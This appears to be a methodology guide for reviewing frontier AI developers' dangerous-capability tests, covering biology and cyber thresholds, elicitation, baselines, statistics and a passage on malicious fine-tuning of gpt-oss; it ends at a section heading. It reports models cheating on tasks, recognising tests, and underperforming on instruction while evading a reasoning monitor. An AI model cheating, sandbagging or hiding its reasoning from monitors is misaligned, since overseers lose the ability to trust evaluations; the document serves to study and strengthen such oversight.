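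To judge whether gaps like this matter, the reviewer needs the whole threat model, including the routes the developer considered and dropped. The reviewer also needs the notes of the experts the developer consulted, with any disagreements left in. The Frontier Model Forum says developers usually build threat scenarios from historical data and experts' analysis of what models will be able to do. The reviewer can ask which historical cases the developer used and whether the expert analysis predates the current model.

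The details needed for this check are unlikely to be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from biological safety tests by who should see it. Task examples, main findings and the study's limitations can go to everyone, but fully specified threat models and in-depth methods go only to trusted networks. This precaution is reasonable, but it means a reviewer with only the system card can't check whether the tests measure the danger.

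### From the threshold to the tasks

Developers define thresholds in words, which testers have to translate into something they can count. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical cyber capability is that a model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". To test for that, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", which ones count as "hardened", and how many attempts the model gets. The reviewer should ask for those decisions in writing, with a date that shows they came before the results.

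The tasks then have to match the definition. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. That result alone doesn't put Astra at the Critical level, because the definition concerns flaws nobody has found yet. In one task, Astra could not exploit the given flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that.

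OpenAI then built a version that contained only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is much closer to the definition. The mismatch in ExploitBench did no harm in this case because better evidence, including the expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, supported the same conclusion.

ExploitBench supplies the patch, which makes it easier than a real attack. Like the multiple-choice laboratory questions, it is therefore better for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. A hard task is good for confirming a danger, since a model that passes it can presumably do easier things too. A common mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because it failed a hard task. The reviewer can check for this mistake by asking whether an attacker would need the skill that the task requires. If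 an attacker could get the same result another way, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, has enough detail to follow the whole chain. The first four tests in the table below are for the High threshold, and their scores are upper bounds because refusals are counted as correct. The other four are for the Critical threshold, and the table gives the best score OpenAI reported for any version of the model.

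| Test | What the model has to do | Part of the threat it covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images | Laboratory work | 31% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correct errors in published procedures (108 questions) | Laboratory work | 54% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | All five stages of creating a biological threat | 80% | 90.0% |
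| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | Laboratory work | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| AAV packaging | Predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | Designing something new | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | Predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein | Designing something new | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Predict which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | Designing something new | 0.75 | 0.45 |
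| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Predict the next mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | Designing something new | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

OpenAI concentrates on laboratory work for the High threshold because it believes hands-on skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. Someone planning an attack also has to choose, obtain, prepare and release an agent, and among the four tests only the 60 multiple-choice questions cover those stages. If the questions are spread evenly across the five stages, there are twelve for each. A single overall score could also hide that the model answers every question about one stage correctly.

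SecureBio filled one of the gaps by testing whether Astra could help someone get past the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. A helpful-only version scored 0.728, barely above its predecessor, but it gave the first full-mark answer SecureBio had seen. SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan in that answer was practical. OpenAI reports the result without an indicative threshold, so it is unclear what score would have changed the decision.

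The gaps matter less because OpenAI concluded that Astra is at the High level, and another high score on a test for some other stage would not have changed that. If all four scores had been low, a reviewer would have had to examine much more closely whether every route requires the laboratory skills covered by the questions.

It is harder to defend how high the thresholds are set. For virology troubleshooting, OpenAI uses the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, which is 31 per cent. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent, so a model that scored 28 per cent would beat the average virologist and still fall below the threshold. Such a model could surely be of some use to a novice. A score below the threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, even though a score above it is good evidence of danger. ProtocolQA, the one test that Astra missed, uses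 the same percentile.

For the Critical level, OpenAI names two bottlenecks, creative ideation and the design of new pathogens. All four tests concern design and require predictions. In September, no test had a threshold for ideation or for completing the engineering cycle without human help, even though that last ability alone would make a model Critical.

OpenAI calls its tasks proxies, noting, for example, that the viruses in one of them infect only bacteria. It also argues that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited capability. This argument from an easy task works only if designing a dangerous protein requires being good at the kind of prediction it tests. SecureBio's results give some reason to doubt that. Astra did no better than its predecessor at predicting AAV packaging, yet the two versions SecureBio tested were the first models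 it had seen generate designable proteins within its limits on time and computing power. Models' abilities to predict and to design may therefore be improving at different rates.

The indicative thresholds for three of the Critical tests draw on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. A reviewer would want each expert's answer, the exact question, and the date. If the answers for SHP2 ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, the threshold of 0.60 would be the midpoint of widely differing opinions, and Astra's score of 0.40 would already exceed the level that some experts gave.

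The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra addresses both missing parts, as shown by excerpts in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms without guidance once it had started, a job that would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for this test. To test ideation, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get new and dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

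That evidence is useful but doesn't quite fit the threshold. OpenAI told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialized knowledge would, but the Critical definition concerns help for an expert, who would ask better questions. OpenAI withholds the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, so a methodology reviewer would have to read the experts' report on site. In the same card, OpenAI separates the tests it uses to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". A reviewer should ask what would move a test from one category to the other, because a worrying result on an informational test has no agreed consequence.

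### Trials in a real laboratory

All four tests for the High threshold consist of written questions, while the threat is a person handling cells and chemicals. The direct way to close this gap is a wet-lab uplift trial, in which novices carry out a threat simulation in a real laboratory. Such a trial doesn't require assuming that one particular skill is the bottleneck, because participants have to get past every obstacle in that part of the work, including ones the developer didn't think of.

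A research group called Active Site ran such a trial in 2025, and the models did not make the novices more successful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). For example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them. A 2026 model gets both right, and they found that the advice had become more accurate over that period. The obvious explanation for the trial's result had been that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by doing the work. Better models would not help much with that, so developers could have taken some comfort from the result.

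The trial remains good evidence about the models its participants used, but it is weak evidence about later ones, since at least part of what held the novices back was a fault that has been disappearing from newer models. OpenAI writes that further wet-lab studies "may ultimately change" its decision to treat Astra as High. If it ever relaxes safeguards on the basis of such studies, reviewers should first check which model the participants used, because trials take so long that the developer may well have replaced it since.

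Reviewers also need to know how hard the tasks were. If almost nobody finishes, with or without the model, the trial will show little difference between the groups even if the model helped people get further, so reviewers should ask for the results of each step. They should compare the participants with the people in the threat model, and ask how much time and practice with the model the participants had, because someone planning an attack can keep trying for a year. A small trial can also miss a real effect by chance.

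Trials cost too much for developers to run one for every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using them occasionally to check assumptions about bottlenecks. Conversations like those Rodriguez and colleagues read seem especially useful for this. If the novices failed because of mistakes that a set of written questions would have caught, the questions measure something relevant. If the model's advice was correct and the novices failed anyway, the developer is probably testing the wrong thing.

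### The decision rule

Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat it as High. One of the three, the tacit-knowledge test, counts only because OpenAI scored refusals as correct answers. Without that adjustment, Astra scored 63.3 per cent, well below the threshold of 80. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests a model has to pass to be High. This may soon matter, because OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, since models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. That would leave virology troubleshooting, which Astra passed, and ProtocolQA, which it didn't. A reviewer should ask now how OpenAI would classify a model that passed only one of the two remaining tests.

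A fixed rule would settle this in advance, for example by rating a model High if it passes any one test. The alternative is holistic judgement, in which the developer weighs all the evidence together. Anthropic relied heavily on judgement when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It argued that the model could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the task-based tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

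Companies have good reasons to use judgement. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show whether the model is slightly or far above the level the test requires. New tests take time to build, and their thresholds date quickly. OpenAI has retired both of the benchmarks it used to identify High cyber capability, and it replaced two of its three Critical biology tests within one release. Models also acquire abilities that no existing benchmark covers, and a company that strictly followed its old thresholds would ignore any effect of those abilities on risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use as an example and describes how subject experts judge whether such a new ability changes the risk.

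The drawback is that a reviewer has very little to check. With a fixed threshold, an outsider can look at the score, the threshold and the date the developer set it, and say whether the conclusion follows. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a survey of its staff. The 16 people's opinion is worth having because they know the model well, but they also work for the company that wants to release it. They may have different ideas of what it means to automate a job "easily". The result also depends on how the company counts the answers. If it goes by the majority, seven of the 16 could believe that the model can already do the job, which most people would find alarming, and the official answer would still be no.

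The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind similar advice. This advice is hard to follow for automated research, because a quantitative threshold requires a test that is still difficult enough to measure the model's ability. An arbitrary number could be worse than an honest qualitative judgment, because it looks more certain than it is.

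It matters a great deal whether a company judges that its model may be dangerous or that it is safe. When OpenAI first announced its concern about the cyber abilities of its next model, it relied on test results and expert assessments and said only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* uses similar language for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company released that model with the same biological and chemical protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" (CB-1 is a level in its framework). Neither company had to prove that its model was dangerous. If either was wrong, the result was some unnecessary safeguards, and outsiders have little reason to object.

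A company's judgement can also go against its commercial interest. OpenAI decided in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a generally critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for "admitting this rather than dodging". He is less comfortable with the reassuring biology results, because the model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested.

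Outside review is most needed when staff clear a model on judgement, as happened with Opus 4.6. A workable compromise would be for the developer to set numerical thresholds before each round of tests and use them to determine the default classification. Staff could then raise the classification on judgement alone. To lower it, or to clear a model when the tests are no longer informative, they would have to write down their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds, and show both to the reviewers before the release.

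### What the developer has to write down

Reviewers can't follow this chain if the developer didn't record it, and they can use reporting standards as a list of what to ask for. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses STREAM to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. It argues that fuller reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods.

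A methodology reviewer also sees internal documents, so for each item on the list, the reviewer can note whether the information is in the published report, only in the internal files, or nowhere. If a threshold's justification is only in the files, the developer has a disclosure problem that it can fix quickly, but if nobody ever wrote a justification, the threshold itself is in doubt.

The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so other kinds of evidence need other reporting checklists. For tests in which a model works through a long task with tools, OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim the test supports, the content of the tasks, the exact system tested, its budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking and leaked answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly asks evaluators to state a test's purpose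 and the context of use it is meant to inform. Doing so often shows that a test doesn't fit its purpose. For example, a developer that writes "this test is meant to rule out help for experts" will find it harder to rely on prompts written in the style of a beginner.

The Frontier Model Forum lists a laboratory trial's limitations and a profile of its participants among the details that developers can safely publish. A staff survey needs its own list, so the reviewer should ask how the company chose the respondents, what their jobs are, and whether they knew the planned release date when they answered. The reviewer should also ask for the exact wording of the questions and every individual answer with the names removed.

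## Checking elicitation, human baselines and statistics

A set of laboratory questions can fit the threat model well and still lead to the wrong conclusion. If evaluators put too little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, it looks safer than it is. The human baseline may come from a dozen people who rushed, and with few questions, the gap between their score and the model's could be due to chance. A poor baseline or a small sample can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

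### Elicitation

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software around the model might produce higher scores. This is true of any capability test, so the reviewer has to judge how much higher the scores could be.

Elicitation can change a model's measured performance a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, mentions research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report models' abilities, cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation moved scores on some multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did. A developer that clears a new model by comparing it with an older one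 could therefore rank the two in the wrong order if it put less work into eliciting the new model's abilities.

The reviewer should start by confirming which model answered the questions. When outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a safety filter flagged some of their prompts. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Anyone who didn't search the logs could have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal.

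How a developer counts refusals can decide the result, as it did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. Astra's published scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and six mistakes. Astra passes the threshold if the refusals count as correct and misses it if they count as wrong. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, gives a score of 86 per cent, which is also a pass. OpenAI's choice to count them as correct is cautious, but it doesn't show whether Astra could answer those 16 questions, which may well cover the most dangerous topics. The reviewer should ask for a helpful-only version's answers to them.

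Helpful-only versions are not always better at the task, though. On OpenAI's test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On the coronavirus test, the helpful-only version scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42. The differences may be noise, or the training that removes refusals may reduce the model's skill. Either way, the developer should test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did.

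The software around the model, called the harness, matters more as tasks get longer. It supplies prompts and tools, tracks earlier steps and handles retries. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at attacking simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant parts in view, so a test with a simpler harness would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models through Codex, its coding agent, because many users will have access to it.

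Further training on the skill being tested can raise scores again, and it is especially important when attackers can train the model themselves, as they can with the gpt-oss models. But if the developer tunes its prompts or trains the model on questions it later uses for the test, the model may do well only on those questions, which inflates its scores. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual remedy, which is to use separate tasks for elicitation and testing.

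UK AISI also has its researchers run a pilot study, fix gross failures and record the techniques that didn't help. Reviewers should ask developers for a similar record. Further elicitation would probably reveal little new capability if a developer has tried fifteen techniques and the last ten added nothing, but it would probably reveal more if the developer has tried only two and both helped.

### Broken tasks and cheating

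A model can also fail because the task is faulty. OpenAI's examples include missing files, unreliable tools and graders that expect details not requested in the question. Reviewers can find these faults by reading a sample of failed runs, starting with those behind any score that looks strange.

The Astra system card reports one such score, on the retired test with five candidate proteins and a single binder. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0 per cent, although the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. If only the exact answer counts and there is one task for each of the 492 binding sites in the data, a model that guessed at random would get about 16 right, so ignorance alone doesn't easily explain a zero. Perhaps Astra always named two or more proteins, which could never be correct with a single binder. A reviewer would want to read the transcripts before accepting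 the score as evidence that Astra lacks the skill.

OpenAI had relied on this test a month earlier. According to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), an updated GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the Critical level for biology because it missed the thresholds on the protein-binding test and a DNA-design test. OpenAI skipped the remaining test because, under its majority rule, the result could not change the outcome. In September it retired both tests it had relied on. The August conclusion was probably right, because the earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol had also fallen short on the skipped test. But a developer should be confident in the tests it has run before using their results to justify skipping another.

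Cheating makes scores harder to interpret because there is no obviously correct way to count it. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task, in human working hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.

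METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Counting cheating as failure is questionable when the finding is "not capable", because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. If there is time, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again.

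### Repeated attempts and computing effort

Attackers can try more than once. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent. A developer that reports only the average for a single attempt would publish the 10 per cent figure.

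The formula is wrong if the attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a model averages 10 per cent on 50 tasks. It might have a 10 per cent chance on each task, in which case 12 attempts at each would solve about 36 of them. Or it might always solve the same five and never the other 45, so extra attempts would add nothing. The average is the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the result of every attempt on every task.

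The number of attempts the model gets should also be realistic. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out at once whether the attack worked and can let the model keep trying, but someone with twelve different laboratory procedures, one of them correct, may have to spend weeks at the bench to find out which. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At $20 an attempt and a 10 per cent success rate, a success costs $200 on average, which even an attacker with little money could afford.

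Models can also spend more effort on a single attempt. The usual measure is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. To see whether a score has levelled off, the developer can run the test at several budgets, each ten times the last, and plot the results. Here are invented scores for two models on a test with a threshold of 50 per cent:

| Budget per attempt | Model A | Model B |
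|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 12% |
| 10 million tokens | 44% | 24% |
| 100 million tokens | 46% | 36% |

Both models stay below the threshold, and Model A is ahead at every token budget. But Model A has nearly stopped improving, while Model B gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continues, Model B will pass the threshold before 10 billion tokens. A reviewer could accept that Model A falls short with this harness. For Model B, the developer can say only that it falls short at 100 million tokens.

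Real results can look like Model B's. When UK AISI raised the token budget in a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI describes this experiment in its advice to evaluators and says that such a score does not show the most a model can do. Even when performance stops rising, the cause may be the harness. If the software discards earlier work when the model's memory is full, more tokens will help little, and the developer should try another harness before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

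No developer can put unlimited effort into elicitation, so each has to decide when to stop. The sensible limit is what the attackers in its threat model could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they justify their elicitation this way. It gave 75 per cent on this criterion to a framework that links elicitation to attackers' resources and names techniques such as fine-tuning, but doesn't specify what those resources are. Reviewers should ask how much money, computing time and technical skill the developer assumed attackers would have. They should also ask for some margin, because users will discover better techniques after release.

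### Models that recognise tests or hold back

More elicitation effort doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose. To underperform only in tests, a model would have to recognise that it is being tested, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

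The experiment shows what models can do when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The models also seem to react partly to style, since every judge in one part of the study found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use.

Developers and evaluators check whether models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested by looking at the reasoning they write out before they answer. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In September 2026, Apollo found such reasoning in 41 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 51 per cent. These rates are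 minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic also reports a sharp increase in Claude Sonnet 5, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Apollo was testing whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage their work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A model recognising that it is being tested is a smaller problem for capability tests, because recognition doesn't help it answer questions that are beyond its ability. A high score therefore remains good evidence of ability as long as the model didn't cheat, but a low score may not show a lack of it.

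So far there is little sign that models underperform on their own initiative in capability tests. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block its release, but the model still answered almost every question correctly. However, in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, which may be why it answered honestly.

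Developers may not notice when a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, whereas the monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a software test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

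Astra did this only when instructed, which is very different from doing it unasked. But the 16-point drop is almost twice the gap between Astra's score and the threshold on ProtocolQA, the one High biology test it missed. A developer that concludes "not capable" from a gap of that size now needs another reason to believe the model was not holding back.

To check whether a model is scoring below its ability, reviewers can compare its scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skill. If a new model did worse than its predecessor, they can ask why. The developer can also train the model briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If the score then jumps, the model probably had the knowledge already, because brief training is unlikely to teach a difficult subject from nothing. None of these checks is conclusive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety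 Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, and Astra's success at hiding its mistakes supports that judgment.

### Human baselines

OpenAI uses experts' scores to set the thresholds for its High biology tests. If it measures the experts' performance inaccurately, the thresholds will be wrong, however carefully it tests the model.

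UK AISI lists the main choices in designing a human baseline: how much expertise the participants have, how long they get, whether they can use the internet, how they are rewarded for doing well, and how the organisers check that they are paying attention. A reviewer can often work out in which direction a fault biases the result. If tired volunteers without internet access compete with a model that has a search tool, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. If specialists get a week and a bonus for each correct answer, while an attacker would have fewer advantages, the baseline may be high enough to hide a real danger.

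The threshold for the tacit-knowledge test, 80 per cent, is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than a typical member's. If eleven experts each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, so a model as good as any one of them would fall well short of the group. For the other three tests, OpenAI uses the score of an individual at about the 80th percentile, so the four thresholds don't represent the same level of skill.

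The number of people tested also affects how reliable a human baseline is. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their 80th percentile score was 54 per cent. For TroubleshootingBench, it tested 12 experts, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4 per cent. With only 12 people, an 80th percentile depends on the two or three best performers, and one strong or weak recruit can shift it by several points.

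A small group of experts gives only a rough estimate of a population's 80th percentile. If 12 experts are drawn at random from a large population, there is a 7 per cent chance (0.8^12) that all of them score below the true 80th percentile. The range from the sixth-best score to the best contains the true figure only about 91 per cent of the time. With 19 experts, the range from the eighth-best score to the best contains it about 96 per cent of the time. Both ranges span roughly the upper half of the group. Reviewers should ask for the individual scores to see how far apart they are.

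They should also ask how many questions each expert answered. Suppose every expert would get 30 per cent right in the long run, but each answers only 20 questions. The 80th percentile will then be about 39 per cent. The extra nine points are due to chance, but they raise the threshold and so make a false negative more likely. The problem is smaller if every expert answers all 156 questions, although few are willing to answer that many.

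### Margins of error

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions the developer might have asked. For n independent questions and a score of p, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Astra scored 45.4 per cent with refusals counted as correct, which gives a range of roughly 36 to 55. The threshold of 54 is just inside that range, though a one-sided test would narrowly put the true score below it. The result is borderline, and both calculations treat the threshold as exact, although it comes from 19 people.

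Running the same questions a hundred times would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the developer would still have only 108 questions, which might happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. A model that knows a procedure well will tend to get all three right, so the second and third answers add less information than the first. If r is the correlation between answers about the same procedure, the effective number of questions is 156 / (1 + 2r).

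| Correlation within a procedure | Effective number of questions | Margin of error at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 78 | 11 points |
| 1 | 52 | 14 points |

This makes no difference for Astra's adjusted score of 63.5 per cent, which is 27 points above the threshold. Its unadjusted score of 48.4 per cent is only 12 points above, so the correlation could affect whether the gap is larger than the margin. A developer can estimate the correlation from its own results.

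Scores of zero are the hardest to interpret. In its simulated networks, OpenAI gives a model 16 trials at each scenario and records a pass if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 16 trials of a scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic. That isn't clear evidence that the model can't do the task, because a model with a true success rate of 17 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of failing 16 times in a row (0.83^16). The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore 17 per cent. An attacker whose model succeeded that often would have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts.

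The true rate is probably much lower than the upper bound, and could be zero, but 16 trials can't rule out a rate that would matter to a patient attacker. To get the upper bound below 5 per cent, the developer needs 59 trials without a success, and to get it below 1 per cent it needs 299. That many trials may be impractical for long and expensive tasks. The developer should then report the upper bound and not write that the model "cannot" do the task.

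Small numbers of trials can also produce erratic results from one model to the next. In another of OpenAI's scenarios, on getting around a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The models may really have gained and lost the skill, but a model with a constant 5 per cent success rate would pass 56 per cent of the time under this rule, so the whole sequence could be due to chance. Reporting the number of successes in each set of 16 trials would be much more informative than reporting only a pass or fail.

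### A checklist for reviewers

Readers of a system card can seldom make all these checks themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that the report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable reporting criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. A methodology reviewer can ask the developer for the missing information.

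Nobody seems to have counted how often each fault changes a conclusion, so the order below is a judgment based on published cases. Differences in how refusals, effort and cheating are treated have changed published results considerably. For sample size, baselines and deliberate underperformance, the cases show only how a conclusion could be wrong. Deliberate underperformance comes last because nobody has caught a model doing it in these tests without being asked to, but it would be the most serious fault if it happened.

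| What to check | What to ask for | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and model version | Logs showing which model answered, and a helpful-only version's answers to every refused question | Astra's tacit-knowledge score rose from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct |
| Elicitation effort | Scores at several budgets and with more than one harness, every attempt on every task, and a list of techniques that failed | Ten times the budget improved performance in UK AISI's simulated network by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off |
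| Cheating and broken tasks | Transcripts of successes and failures, and new runs after repairs | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating |
| Number of questions and trials | Margins of error, groups of related questions, and an upper bound for every zero | Successive OpenAI models passed, failed, passed and failed the same firewall scenario, with 16 trials each |
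| Human baseline | Individual scores, recruitment, time, tools, pay, and the number of questions each person answered | Astra missed the ProtocolQA threshold by 9 points, and the threshold came from 19 people |
| Deliberate underperformance | Scores on harmless tasks that need the same skill, and scores before and after brief further training | On instruction, Astra lowered its WMDP score by 16 points, and when told to hide this it usually escaped the monitor |

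## Worked example: the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to check how it was testing a model called gpt-oss-120b. This is the clearest public case of a methodology review because both OpenAI and one of the reviewers, METR, published accounts of it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't add safeguards to the downloaded copies or take them back. An attacker with a copy can also train away many of its existing safeguards. OpenAI doesn't release a model it rates High for dangerous capabilities without sufficient safeguards, so a High rating would probably have stopped the release.

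### Malicious fine-tuning

OpenAI trained the model as an attacker might and tested the result, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, because testing the model as released would have shown little about what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but lacks the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

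OpenAI first used reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the trainer wants, to reduce the model's refusals of unsafe prompts to almost zero. The company then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another in hacking, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It compared both with o3, an OpenAI model it had already judged below High. It also compared the biology version with human experts and with other companies' open-weight models.

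The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On ProtocolQA, the 108 questions about errors in published procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent and further below OpenAI's main baseline of 54. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In cybersecurity, no version completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

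OpenAI also estimated how much persistence would help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues adjusted the usual formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 if later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures. With an α of 0.5, 16 attempts are equivalent to four independent ones. Extrapolating from the model's results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. They think a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

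The decision then went to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards. The group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025.

### How the review worked

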